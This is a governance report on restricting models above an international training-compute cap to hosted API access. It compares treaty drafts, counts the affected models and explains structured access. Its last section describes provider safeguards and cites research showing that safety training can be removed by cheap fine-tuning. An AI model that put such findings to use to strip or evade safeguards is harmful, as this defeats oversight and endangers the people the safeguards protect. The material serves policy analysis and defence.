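# API-only access for AI models trained above a compute cap

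## What an API-only tier is and what else could be done with models above a cap

An API-only tier is a possible rule for AI models that already exist when an international compute cap takes effect. The cap would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than a set amount of computation, and some existing models would already exceed it. Their developers could keep offering them to the public, but only as a service. Users would send requests to computers that the provider controls and receive answers, but not a copy of the model. The two obvious alternatives are to leave such models alone or to take them out of use.

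### Weights, access and training compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, or even trillions. Using a finished model means running an input through the weights to compute an output, which engineers call inference. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and copy it again.

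Developers release models in two main ways. They can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or they can keep the weights on their own machines and those of chosen hosts, which makes it closed-weight, and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests and returns the model's answers. Programmers usually use "API" more narrowly, but for the purposes of a rule, API access also includes chat apps and agent products, because the provider keeps the weights in all of them. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, calls this kind of arrangement structured access.

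Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, to train, but may then run on a cluster of only a few. A copy of the finished weights running in a back room is therefore harder for an inspector to find than a training site the size of a warehouse.

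Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, each of them one FLOP, that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each training token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their weights on any given token, so only these "active" parameters count. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

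That is close to the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which argues for an international halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft treaty is the most useful one for this report. They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations.

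The estimate covers the first long training run. Developers then carry out post-training, further rounds that turn the raw model into a usable product, and a drafter has to decide how to count those. The drafter also has to define the unit of compute. Scher and colleagues count operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher figure. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting the shorter formats now common in training. A model near the cap could therefore exceed it under one treaty but not under another that sets the same number.

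### Three ways to treat a model that already exists

Drafters use compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, which are what worry them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* supports this choice mainly on grounds of timing. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, but nobody can know the model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them. Compute tracks ability only roughly, since better data and algorithms yield more capable models for the same number of operations, but inspectors can check it from outside.

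The timing argument does not apply to a model that already exists, because a ban on training cannot undo training that is finished. The model's weights are stored on someone's computers, and people may already rely on it at work. Governments would have to decide separately how to treat it, and they have broadly three options.

One option is to leave models above the cap alone. Customers would keep the service they have, developers could still publish the weights, and inspectors would have nothing new to check. The drawback is that a developer could release a closed model's weights at any time, and no later decision could bring the copies back.

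One option is an API-only tier, which would allow models above the cap to be used only through a hosted service. The public would keep most of a model's usefulness, but the developer could not publish the weights, and customers could not run the model on their own machines. If the weights were already downloadable, this rule could at most stop companies from distributing more copies or offering the model outside approved services. It could not retrieve the copies people already have.

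Or they could withdraw it, ending the service and requiring everyone who holds the weights to delete them. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for scrapping existing stock. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the limits in the 1991 START treaty required Washington and Moscow to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Scher and colleagues use these cases to defend a cap set below the current maximum, though, and do not propose scrapping any models.

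The analogy is weak on verification. A rival navy can watch a battleship being scrapped, but Barnett argues that no state could satisfy another that every copy of a set of weights was gone, even if every copy really were. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the model over many chips and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights. Tamper-proof logs would not rule out a hidden copy, because someone could still extract weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware, and a developer who wanted to cheat could do this far more easily than a thief. Barnett has in mind models much more dangerous than today's, but the reasoning applies regardless of what the model can do.

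Withdrawing a model means ending public access to it and deleting its weights. A government that orders a withdrawal can easily check that access has ended, but it has to take the deletion on trust. An API-only tier has a similar problem, because it is also hard to prove that weights have stayed in one place.

Another argument against withdrawing existing systems is that it would add to the material losses and political difficulty of restraint. Barnett would ideally let people keep using them for this reason, and he expects both burdens to grow as the economy and the armed forces come to depend on AI.

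### Where the published proposals set the cap

The number of models above the cap depends on where the treaty sets it, and published proposals differ widely. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement and found that four specified thresholds. The four were the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre (2023) that he has since revised; and *A Narrow Path*, a plan published by Andrea Miotti and others in 2025.

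| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none listed |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), would be over the cap in the MIRI draft but well below every other cap in the table. Miotti's position moved across the same range, from a prohibition at 10^24 FLOP in his 2023 treaty to one at 10^27 in the 2025 plan.

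Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a strict limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who introduce it more loosely in their paper, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so Al Ramiah and colleagues probably did mean a strict limit.

The cap would also change over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and Barnett gives a range of estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Most drafters therefore allow for the threshold to be revised, and Miotti expects it to come down. If the rule for existing models refers only to "the cap", each reduction will bring in models that were lawful the year before. A drafter who does not intend this should write a date into the rule.

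### What the drafts provide for existing models

Scher and colleagues give the most direct answer on what to do with models already above a cap. They deliberately set their cap of 10^24 FLOP below the frontier, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. They accept that people will keep using these models, because developers will have published the weights of many of them and preventing their use is not feasible. They do think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Their draft agreement therefore classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap, to stop developers from turning old models into new ones. MIRI confirms that models from before the agreement stay in use, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and that owners may post-train them up to the lower limit.

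The reason given for this permission applies only to models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a provider could switch off a closed model tomorrow. The permission still covers closed models, and the draft's notes on monitoring chips treat running existing services such as ChatGPT as a legitimate use. This leniency also rests on a wish to preserve the benefits of current AI and on the view that current models are not dangerous in the sense the draft is concerned with. None of these reasons requires letting developers publish weights they have so far kept closed. Yet the articles on training, chips and chip monitoring do not prevent developers from doing so, and an API-only tier would fill that gap.

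APIs come up once in the notes, in a discussion of countries that refuse to join. Members could bar those countries from renting AI chips remotely or from using models through APIs. Such a rule would limit who may be a customer, but it would not require models to stay hosted, and it would not affect anyone with a downloaded copy.

The leniency also depends on how dangerous existing models are judged to be. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They warn that once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, limits on training no longer suffice and governments must control inference as well. The same applies to a model that can do a substantial part of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up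 for the restrictions on hardware.

Barnett, writing a year later, says that controlling inference would require inspectors to detect forbidden kinds of work on the chips or verify that the chips run only approved models. They would have to cover even small clusters capable of running a dangerous model. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. He too would let people run existing systems, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that someone could modify into dangerous ones.

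It is hard to say whether the judgement will still hold when a treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined that one to two years would pass between its proposal and an agreement taking effect, and noted that frontier models already seemed close to some of the abilities it feared. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The models a treaty covers when it takes effect will include some trained after the drafters made their assessment. If any of them is dangerous in use, leaving it alone would go against the drafters' own warning. A large part of the appeal of an API-only tier is that it is in effect a control on inference for a fixed list of models, with the provider as the first line of enforcement.

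Miotti's treaty, read literally, goes to the other extreme and requires withdrawal. Under Article II, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The substantive articles make no exception for systems that predate the treaty, so a company that merely kept the weights of an over-cap model on a disk would be in breach, as would a person who had downloaded them. Miotti may not have intended this, because his summary of the article mentions only an undertaking not to develop such systems. A rule that borrowed the words "possession and use" would also cover existing models unless it exempted them.

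That treaty's article on emergencies also mentions hosted access. It would require states to develop and test plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and it gives withdrawing API access as an example. That would work only if the model's weights were still closed. Miotti does not conclude that models above the cap should therefore stay hosted, but the example comes close to implying it.

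Aguirre's provisions cover running models as well as training them. Developers would report the total compute used in training and running all models above 10^25 FLOP, or above a processing speed of 10^18 FLOP per second. Under a separate liability regime, those who create or host dangerous systems would be liable, but end users would not. The phrase "all models" has no cutoff date, so existing models would presumably have to be reported too. The reporting requirement and the liability regime would both apply to a company that hosted an over-cap model, but neither would require it to host the model rather than publish it.

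Al Ramiah and colleagues propose model locking, the proposal closest to the mechanics of an API-only tier. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training so that only authorised chips could run the model. The developer could train and test the model, but would need a decryption key from an oversight body, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty organisation, to deploy it or move it elsewhere. Model locking is meant to prevent theft and premature release, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that it would not prevent the developer from misusing the model.

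Locking of this kind has to start with the training run, so it is too late for a model already trained above the cap. A developer could encrypt the existing weights, but unencrypted copies would have existed for months or years, and nobody could show that all of them were gone. The hardware is also not ready, and estimates of the time needed for the remaining research range from one to five years.

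None of these provisions amounts to an API-only tier for models above the cap. Whoever drafts one has to assemble it from arguments made for other purposes: the case for structured access, which concerned how developers should release new models; the MIRI limit on post-training; the work on locking weights to authorised chips; and the observation that a published model cannot be recalled. The parts fit together reasonably well, but no one designed them as a whole, and evidence for one part may not support the whole rule.

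### How to judge the rule

Judging the tier requires two comparisons for each model. The first, with having no rule, estimates how much risk the model would pose if governments did nothing and how much of that risk hosted-only access would remove. This depends on what the developer would have done anyway. If a company was never going to publish its weights, requiring it to keep them closed removes little risk now, though it may guard against a change of mind or ownership. The rule has the greatest effect when the developer would otherwise have released the weights.

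API-only access can also be compared with withdrawing the model. Hosted access leaves some risk, because customers may still get the model to help with something harmful, and thieves may still steal the weights. Withdrawing a closed model would end the first risk, but it would end the second only if the weights were really deleted. The fair comparison is therefore with withdrawal as governments could enforce it. The reduction in risk has to be weighed against everything the public would lose if the service shut down.

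## Listing the models above the cap and what the rule would change for each

A drafter needs a list of the models above the cap, and who has the weights for each, to see where an API-only tier would make a difference. Most developers of the largest models keep the weights private, some have published them, and occasionally a developer has trained a model but not yet offered it to anyone. The share of models in each group depends heavily on the level of the cap.

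### Estimating the compute

The best public list comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose database tracks more than 3,700 models. It has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, the newest from mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Where a developer discloses the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI estimates the compute from their product. Where it knows the hardware and the length of the training run, it estimates the compute from those. For many closed models it knows neither, so it uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, and takes the median of these estimates.

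Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the true training compute of several models and estimating it from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval runs up to a factor of 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above a 10^25 cap.

Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are under 10^25 but cannot confidently rule them out. Three of the four downloadable models on the list have high-precision estimates, but only five of the 28 closed ones do, because developers who publish weights tend to publish the details that an estimate needs. The figures are therefore most reliable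 for downloadable models, which governments can do the least about. To get reliable figures for closed models, a treaty would have to make developers report their compute.

The formula from the previous section fills some of the gaps, but it depends on the token count. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and assume 30 trillion training tokens, since developers often keep that number to themselves:

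6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is just under a cap of 10^25. It would reach the cap with 34 trillion tokens, so whether the rule applies depends on a difference of about 13% in a token count that outsiders have to guess.

Drafters must also decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI does not separately count later versions built on the same base, which is sensible for statistics. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. A rule that counted models the same way would need to state that it also covers later versions. Otherwise, a developer could keep the base model closed and publish a lightly retrained copy.

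### The count at each cap

The next table sorts Epoch AI's 33 models by who has the weights. It then adds some smaller models with known compute and the leading open-weight models of 2026. Each row includes the models in the rows below it, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model.

| Cap (FLOP) | Already closed | Already downloadable | Trained but not released | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
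| 10^24 | 29: those below and Yi-Lightning | 14: those below, DeepSeek-V3/R1, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama-3 70B, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Mistral Large 4 | 1 | The list is partial; the five models of 2026 have no individual estimates |
| 10^25 | 28, including GPT-4 | 4: Llama 3.1-405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2, Grok-2 | 1: Llama 4 Behemoth | 24 of the 33 estimates are low-precision or speculative; some open models of 2026 may belong here |
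| 10^26 | 2: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 0 | The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative; eight closed models have no figure |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The closed flagships of 2026 are missing |

The last row may be out of date, because Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025. The largest model on that list, Grok-3, took a little under half of 10^27 FLOP to train. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will reach 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, most of the models a 10^26 cap would cover are missing from the table, and some of them may have passed 10^27.

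The row for 10^24 is also incomplete. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Subtracting the 33 that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 leaves 17 to 67 between 10^24 and 10^25, but the table names only six released by then. Five of those six are downloadable, so a full list would probably raise the downloadable share. Scher and colleagues also caution that public data supports a confident estimate for only some models.

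These are the models that come up most often in arguments about where to put the cap:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Caps it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Downloadable | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | Downloadable | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Downloadable | 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | No individual estimates; at most about 2 × 10^25 | Downloadable | 10^24 almost certainly; 10^25 possibly |
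| Mistral Large 4 | No estimate | Downloadable since October 2026 | 10^24 almost certainly |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (low-precision) | Closed | 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Closed, release promised | 10^26 |

The upper bound for the four Chinese models comes from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Citing Epoch AI, it reports that as of 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had an estimate above 10^26, and the largest were at roughly 2 × 10^25. One of the largest is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By the company's usual convention, "A95B" means 95 billion active parameters. With the same assumed 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^25, which is consistent with the reported figure.

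A lower bound on training compute is easier to estimate. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes 10^24 FLOP with just over 11 billion active parameters, and the leading open models of 2026 have about a trillion or more total parameters. All five models very likely used at least 10^24 FLOP.

A low cap of 10^24 would cover 29 of the listed closed models and 14 downloadable ones, which are already on other people's computers. Most of the closed models are old. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, and anyone can now download something better, so keeping them closed does no harm but achieves almost nothing. The count suggests that under a high cap nearly all the models are closed, so the API-only tier would matter mainly for models whose developers still plan to publish them.

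### Models whose weights are already public

The rule would change very little for the downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also notes that users can remove the safeguards with minimal effort. A treaty could require DeepSeek to take down its download page, and governments could take legal action against companies that host the model. But it would be more honest to list these models as outside the treaty's reach than to place them in an API-only tier in name only.

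On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the most advanced models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

An exemption of this kind encourages developers to publish early. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies now have a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. The same would happen with an API-only tier, probably on a larger scale, because treaty negotiations take longer than a ministry's consultation. The ministries responded by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this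 in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Registration gives the government a record but doesn't by itself stop a release. A compute treaty would need a firmer measure, such as a promise by the main governments at the start of talks to hold back publication of models above the proposed cap.

### Models that a developer still means to publish

Mistral Large 4 shows how little time there can be to restrict a model before its weights are published. Mistral, a French developer, released a public preview of the trillion-parameter model early in October 2026, trained it for three more weeks, and then published the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release on 29 October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If a treaty with a cap of 10^24 had taken effect in mid-October, an API-only tier would have kept the model on Mistral's servers and those of its hosts.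 A treaty that took effect two weeks later would have been too late, because the weights were already public.

Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the clearest case under a high cap. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported in February that Musk had replied "Yes" when a user of X asked whether the company would release the model openly. No release seems to have followed by late 2026. The promise is still credible because xAI published the weights of Grok-2 in 2025, about a year after that model's launch. Under a cap of 10^26 or lower, the API-only tier would forbid xAI to publish Grok-3's weights.

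The rule would change more for Grok-3 than for any other model in the table, but it might hardly reduce risk. Grok-3 has the highest compute figure on Epoch AI's list, but it dates from February 2025, and the open models of late 2026 have very likely overtaken it with a small fraction of the compute. An API-only tier can make a large difference to safety, compared with having no rule, only if the developer would otherwise be likely to publish the weights and the model can still do things that no downloadable model can. Grok-3 probably meets only the first condition.

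Outsiders can barely count the unreleased models above the cap. One example is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for its training compute. Laboratories may also have finished models that they have never announced. The API-only tier would determine how a company could offer such a model to the public, provided the treaty specifies whether "existing" means trained by the cut-off date or released by it. If it means released, the treaty would need another provision for models that were finished but unreleased by that date.

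### Labs that already withhold their weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep the weights of their leading models closed for commercial and safety reasons. A rule requiring them to continue would change little for them, so its benefit in their case is open to question.

The usual reply is that a company can reverse a business choice more easily than an obligation, and there is good evidence that companies do change how they release models. State of AI, which tracks the industry, records that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion in August 2025, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, has moved in the opposite direction. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that it had released its latest flagship without the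 weights.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is evidence of a change in company policy but only weak evidence that OpenAI would publish an old flagship, because it built gpt-oss as a new model for open release and left GPT-4 and its successors closed. Grok-2 and Mistral Large 4 are better evidence, because their developers first offered them only as a service and later published them.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July also carried on Microsoft's site, argues for open weights by analogy with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. An international treaty would partly answer that complaint because it would bind other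 countries too. It would still favour companies that already sell closed models, and it would remove the main advantage of laboratories that compete by publishing theirs.

The Chinese government has been reconsidering its support for open-weight models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (July 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry called in three leading developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign use of their best models. One option was to forbid public release altogether. Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. The export-control draft followed in October, and Vivek Chilukuri, in the CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw it as a sign that Beijing might be shifting from its long-standing embrace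 of open-weight models.

The Chinese draft is the closest any government has come to proposing an API-only tier. ChinaTalk explains that companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP or two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that access through APIs, websites and apps would remain unrestricted. Foreigners could therefore still use a covered model even if its developer could not send them the weights.

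But the draft may be much looser than an API-only tier. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government would streamline exports involving open-source AI, for instance through automatic licences, so developers might still be able to publish large models after filling in a form. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted in late November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the whole package as a proposal on 3 December.

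The draft's compute threshold would also catch no Chinese model released so far, although four have more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk attributes this to Chinese laboratories being short of chips and building models that use only a small part of their weights at a time, which keeps the FLOP count low for the model's ability. An API-only tier defined only by a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP would also miss these models, even though Chinese laboratories do most of the open publishing.

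On balance, the reply to the objection is good, mainly because publication is irreversible. Companies change hands or run out of money, and new managers see publishing an old model as a cheap way to win over programmers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 28 closed models above 10^25 has an independent 5% chance of being published by its owner during the treaty. The chance that at least one is published is then 1 − 0.95^28, or about 76%. A binding rule is worth having because the combined risk is large, even though the risk from each company is small.

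A cap could also make late releases more harmful. Developers now tend to release a flagship model's weights once it is out of date, as xAI did with Grok-2, and the harm is limited because open competitors have caught up. Under a cap, nobody may train a bigger successor, so a closed model from the last months before the treaty could remain among the most capable for years. Releasing its weights in the third year might do almost as much damage as releasing them in the first. However, its owner would have a stronger commercial reason to keep it closed, since it could not train a replacement above the cap. That makes the owner less likely to release the weights voluntarily, but it doesn't lower the chance that a buyer or a government would release them.

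The tier does nothing to stop a state from keeping a powerful model for its own use. Anthropic argues that whether a model has open weights is irrelevant to the danger of authoritarian governments using AI for military superiority or repression, and that the most dangerous model may be trained in secret and given only to an army.

### How much time closure buys

The value of keeping a model closed depends on how soon a downloadable model can do the same things. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged closed ones by four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks only. The lag is so short partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

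Other measures are less consistent. CNAS reports that Kimi K3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July. But in blind comparisons by Surge Code that Mistral reports, graders preferred the code of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 to that of Mistral Large 4 on 78% of prompts. The lag in a particular skill can be much longer than the four-month average, so a drafter worried about biology, for example, should ask for a measurement in biology.

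If the lag estimate is right, the closed models that can do something no downloadable model can are roughly those released in the four to seven months before the treaty takes effect. The tier would then matter a good deal for perhaps a handful of the dozens of closed models above the cap.

If open models keep improving, either because some countries stay out of the treaty or because the cap is high, closing even those few models gives protection for only about as long as open models lag behind them. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the training compute of Chinese open models, now at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, could grow fiftyfold within the rule. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a relevant objection, that restricting access to one provider may control only who can use an ability easily, while everyone else finds another way to the same result. Four months of protection would still help a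 hospital or a bank that needs to patch its software, but that is a small benefit for an international treaty.

A cap low enough to stop the open models changes the sum. Developers could then catch up only by getting more out of the permitted compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a new model trained at the cap matches an older closed one after

years to match = log(compute of the closed model ÷ cap) ÷ log(r)

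Suppose a closed model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP just before the treaty. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would delay an equally capable model trained under the cap by about 5.7 years, a cap of 10^25 by 3.6 years and a cap of 10^26 by 1.5 years. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, the top of Barnett's range, the delays would be about 18, 11 and 5 months.

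These figures are rough. Progress might slow under a cap, because researchers learn a lot from very large training runs and the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. But the formula assumes that everyone starts from scratch at the cap, when they could start from the best published model, which would be only a few months behind. Under a low cap, that head start matters more than the tier's effect on closed models. The limit on post-training determines what people may do to the published models.

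## What hosting lets a provider control that published weights do not

Closing a model's weights lets the provider limit what users do with the model, and users have no copy from which to remove those limits. Closing the weights does not by itself prevent any misuse. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the reasoning for this arrangement, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as its main example.

### Shevlane's argument

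Shevlane argues that a developer that wants to prevent harmful use must limit who can use the model, for what purposes and with which of its abilities. It must also stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model, or by studying it closely enough to build their own version. Even if a developer carefully trains a model to avoid dangerous subjects, anyone can retrain it to discuss them once the developer publishes the weights. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. They screen orders for anything that could go into a biological weapon, but customers who owned a DNA printer could avoid the screening.

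Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for that code online, after which they could do anything with it. Shevlane concludes that a developer cannot share just enough technical knowledge to allow only the good uses. Hosting avoids this problem because people can use the model without receiving the information needed to copy it.

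He argues that a cloud provider can enforce rules about what customers use a model for, which would be hard to build into software. OpenAI, for instance, let customers use GPT-3 to extract keywords, banned its use for spam and judged social-media applications case by case. He says the provider can also watch how customers use the model, cut off those who break the rules, cap the number of requests and change the rules as it learns more. His summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects become clear it is too late to reverse them. A provider that discovers a serious problem can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model.

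Shevlane also conceded that developers can build some limits into software that runs on the user's machine, for example by encrypting the weights, though he called this an uphill struggle. Some products, such as a self-driving car that may lose its connection, can't depend on a server. Running a service costs more than many academic laboratories can afford, so he suggested a shared host for models from many developers. He accepted that OpenAI's reasons for hosting GPT-3 were partly commercial. He also took seriously the complaint that hosting concentrates power in developers, who may decide badly or in their own interest.

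### One request through a hosted service

If someone asks a hosted model to write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software to break into its records, the provider has about seven chances to intervene.

Users of a hosted model need an account before they can send requests. The provider can ask for proof of identity, turn some customers away and limit how many requests each one sends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company judges to be higher risk, under which its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Someone who downloads weights can run the model without such an account, and the developer usually won't know who they are.

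The provider runs each incoming request through a classifier, a smaller AI system that recognises particular kinds of request. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. A request that triggers one goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A developer can publish a classifier along with a model's weights, but users can run the model without it.

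If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because its developer trained it to. This is the only one of the seven safeguards that comes with downloaded weights, and it is easy to remove by fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues subverted safety training with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken safety training.

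A treaty limit on post-training would not prevent this. Take a hundred examples of 500 tokens each and a model with 70 billion parameters. By the formula for training compute, one pass through the examples takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^4) ≈ 2 × 10^16 FLOP

The MIRI draft would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, about five million times as much.

Hosting a model does not by itself stop customers from removing its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that Qi and colleagues also broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. They needed as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. *MAIAM* describes removing safeguards as far cheaper when weights are public, but on these figures the host's ability to respond matters more than the price. A host can vet the examples that customers submit,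 test the altered model, keep its other screens running around it or stop selling fine-tuning. Nobody can do any of that to a downloaded copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists careful selection of training data among the ways to make open models resist tampering, but an over-cap model has already been trained, so it is too late to apply that advice.

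While a hosted model writes its answer, further classifiers can read the output. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), if they detect a likely violation in a higher-risk case, the service may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the review finds a violation. These checks sometimes make legitimate users wait longer or leave them without an answer. A provider cannot impose them on a model running on a user's own machine.

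The provider also keeps records, whereas someone running a downloaded model decides what records to keep, if any. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' clouds. It promises to use the data only for safety and to log every time a person looks at it. Business customers lose some privacy, and Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the policy has real drawbacks for the company in its dealings with them.

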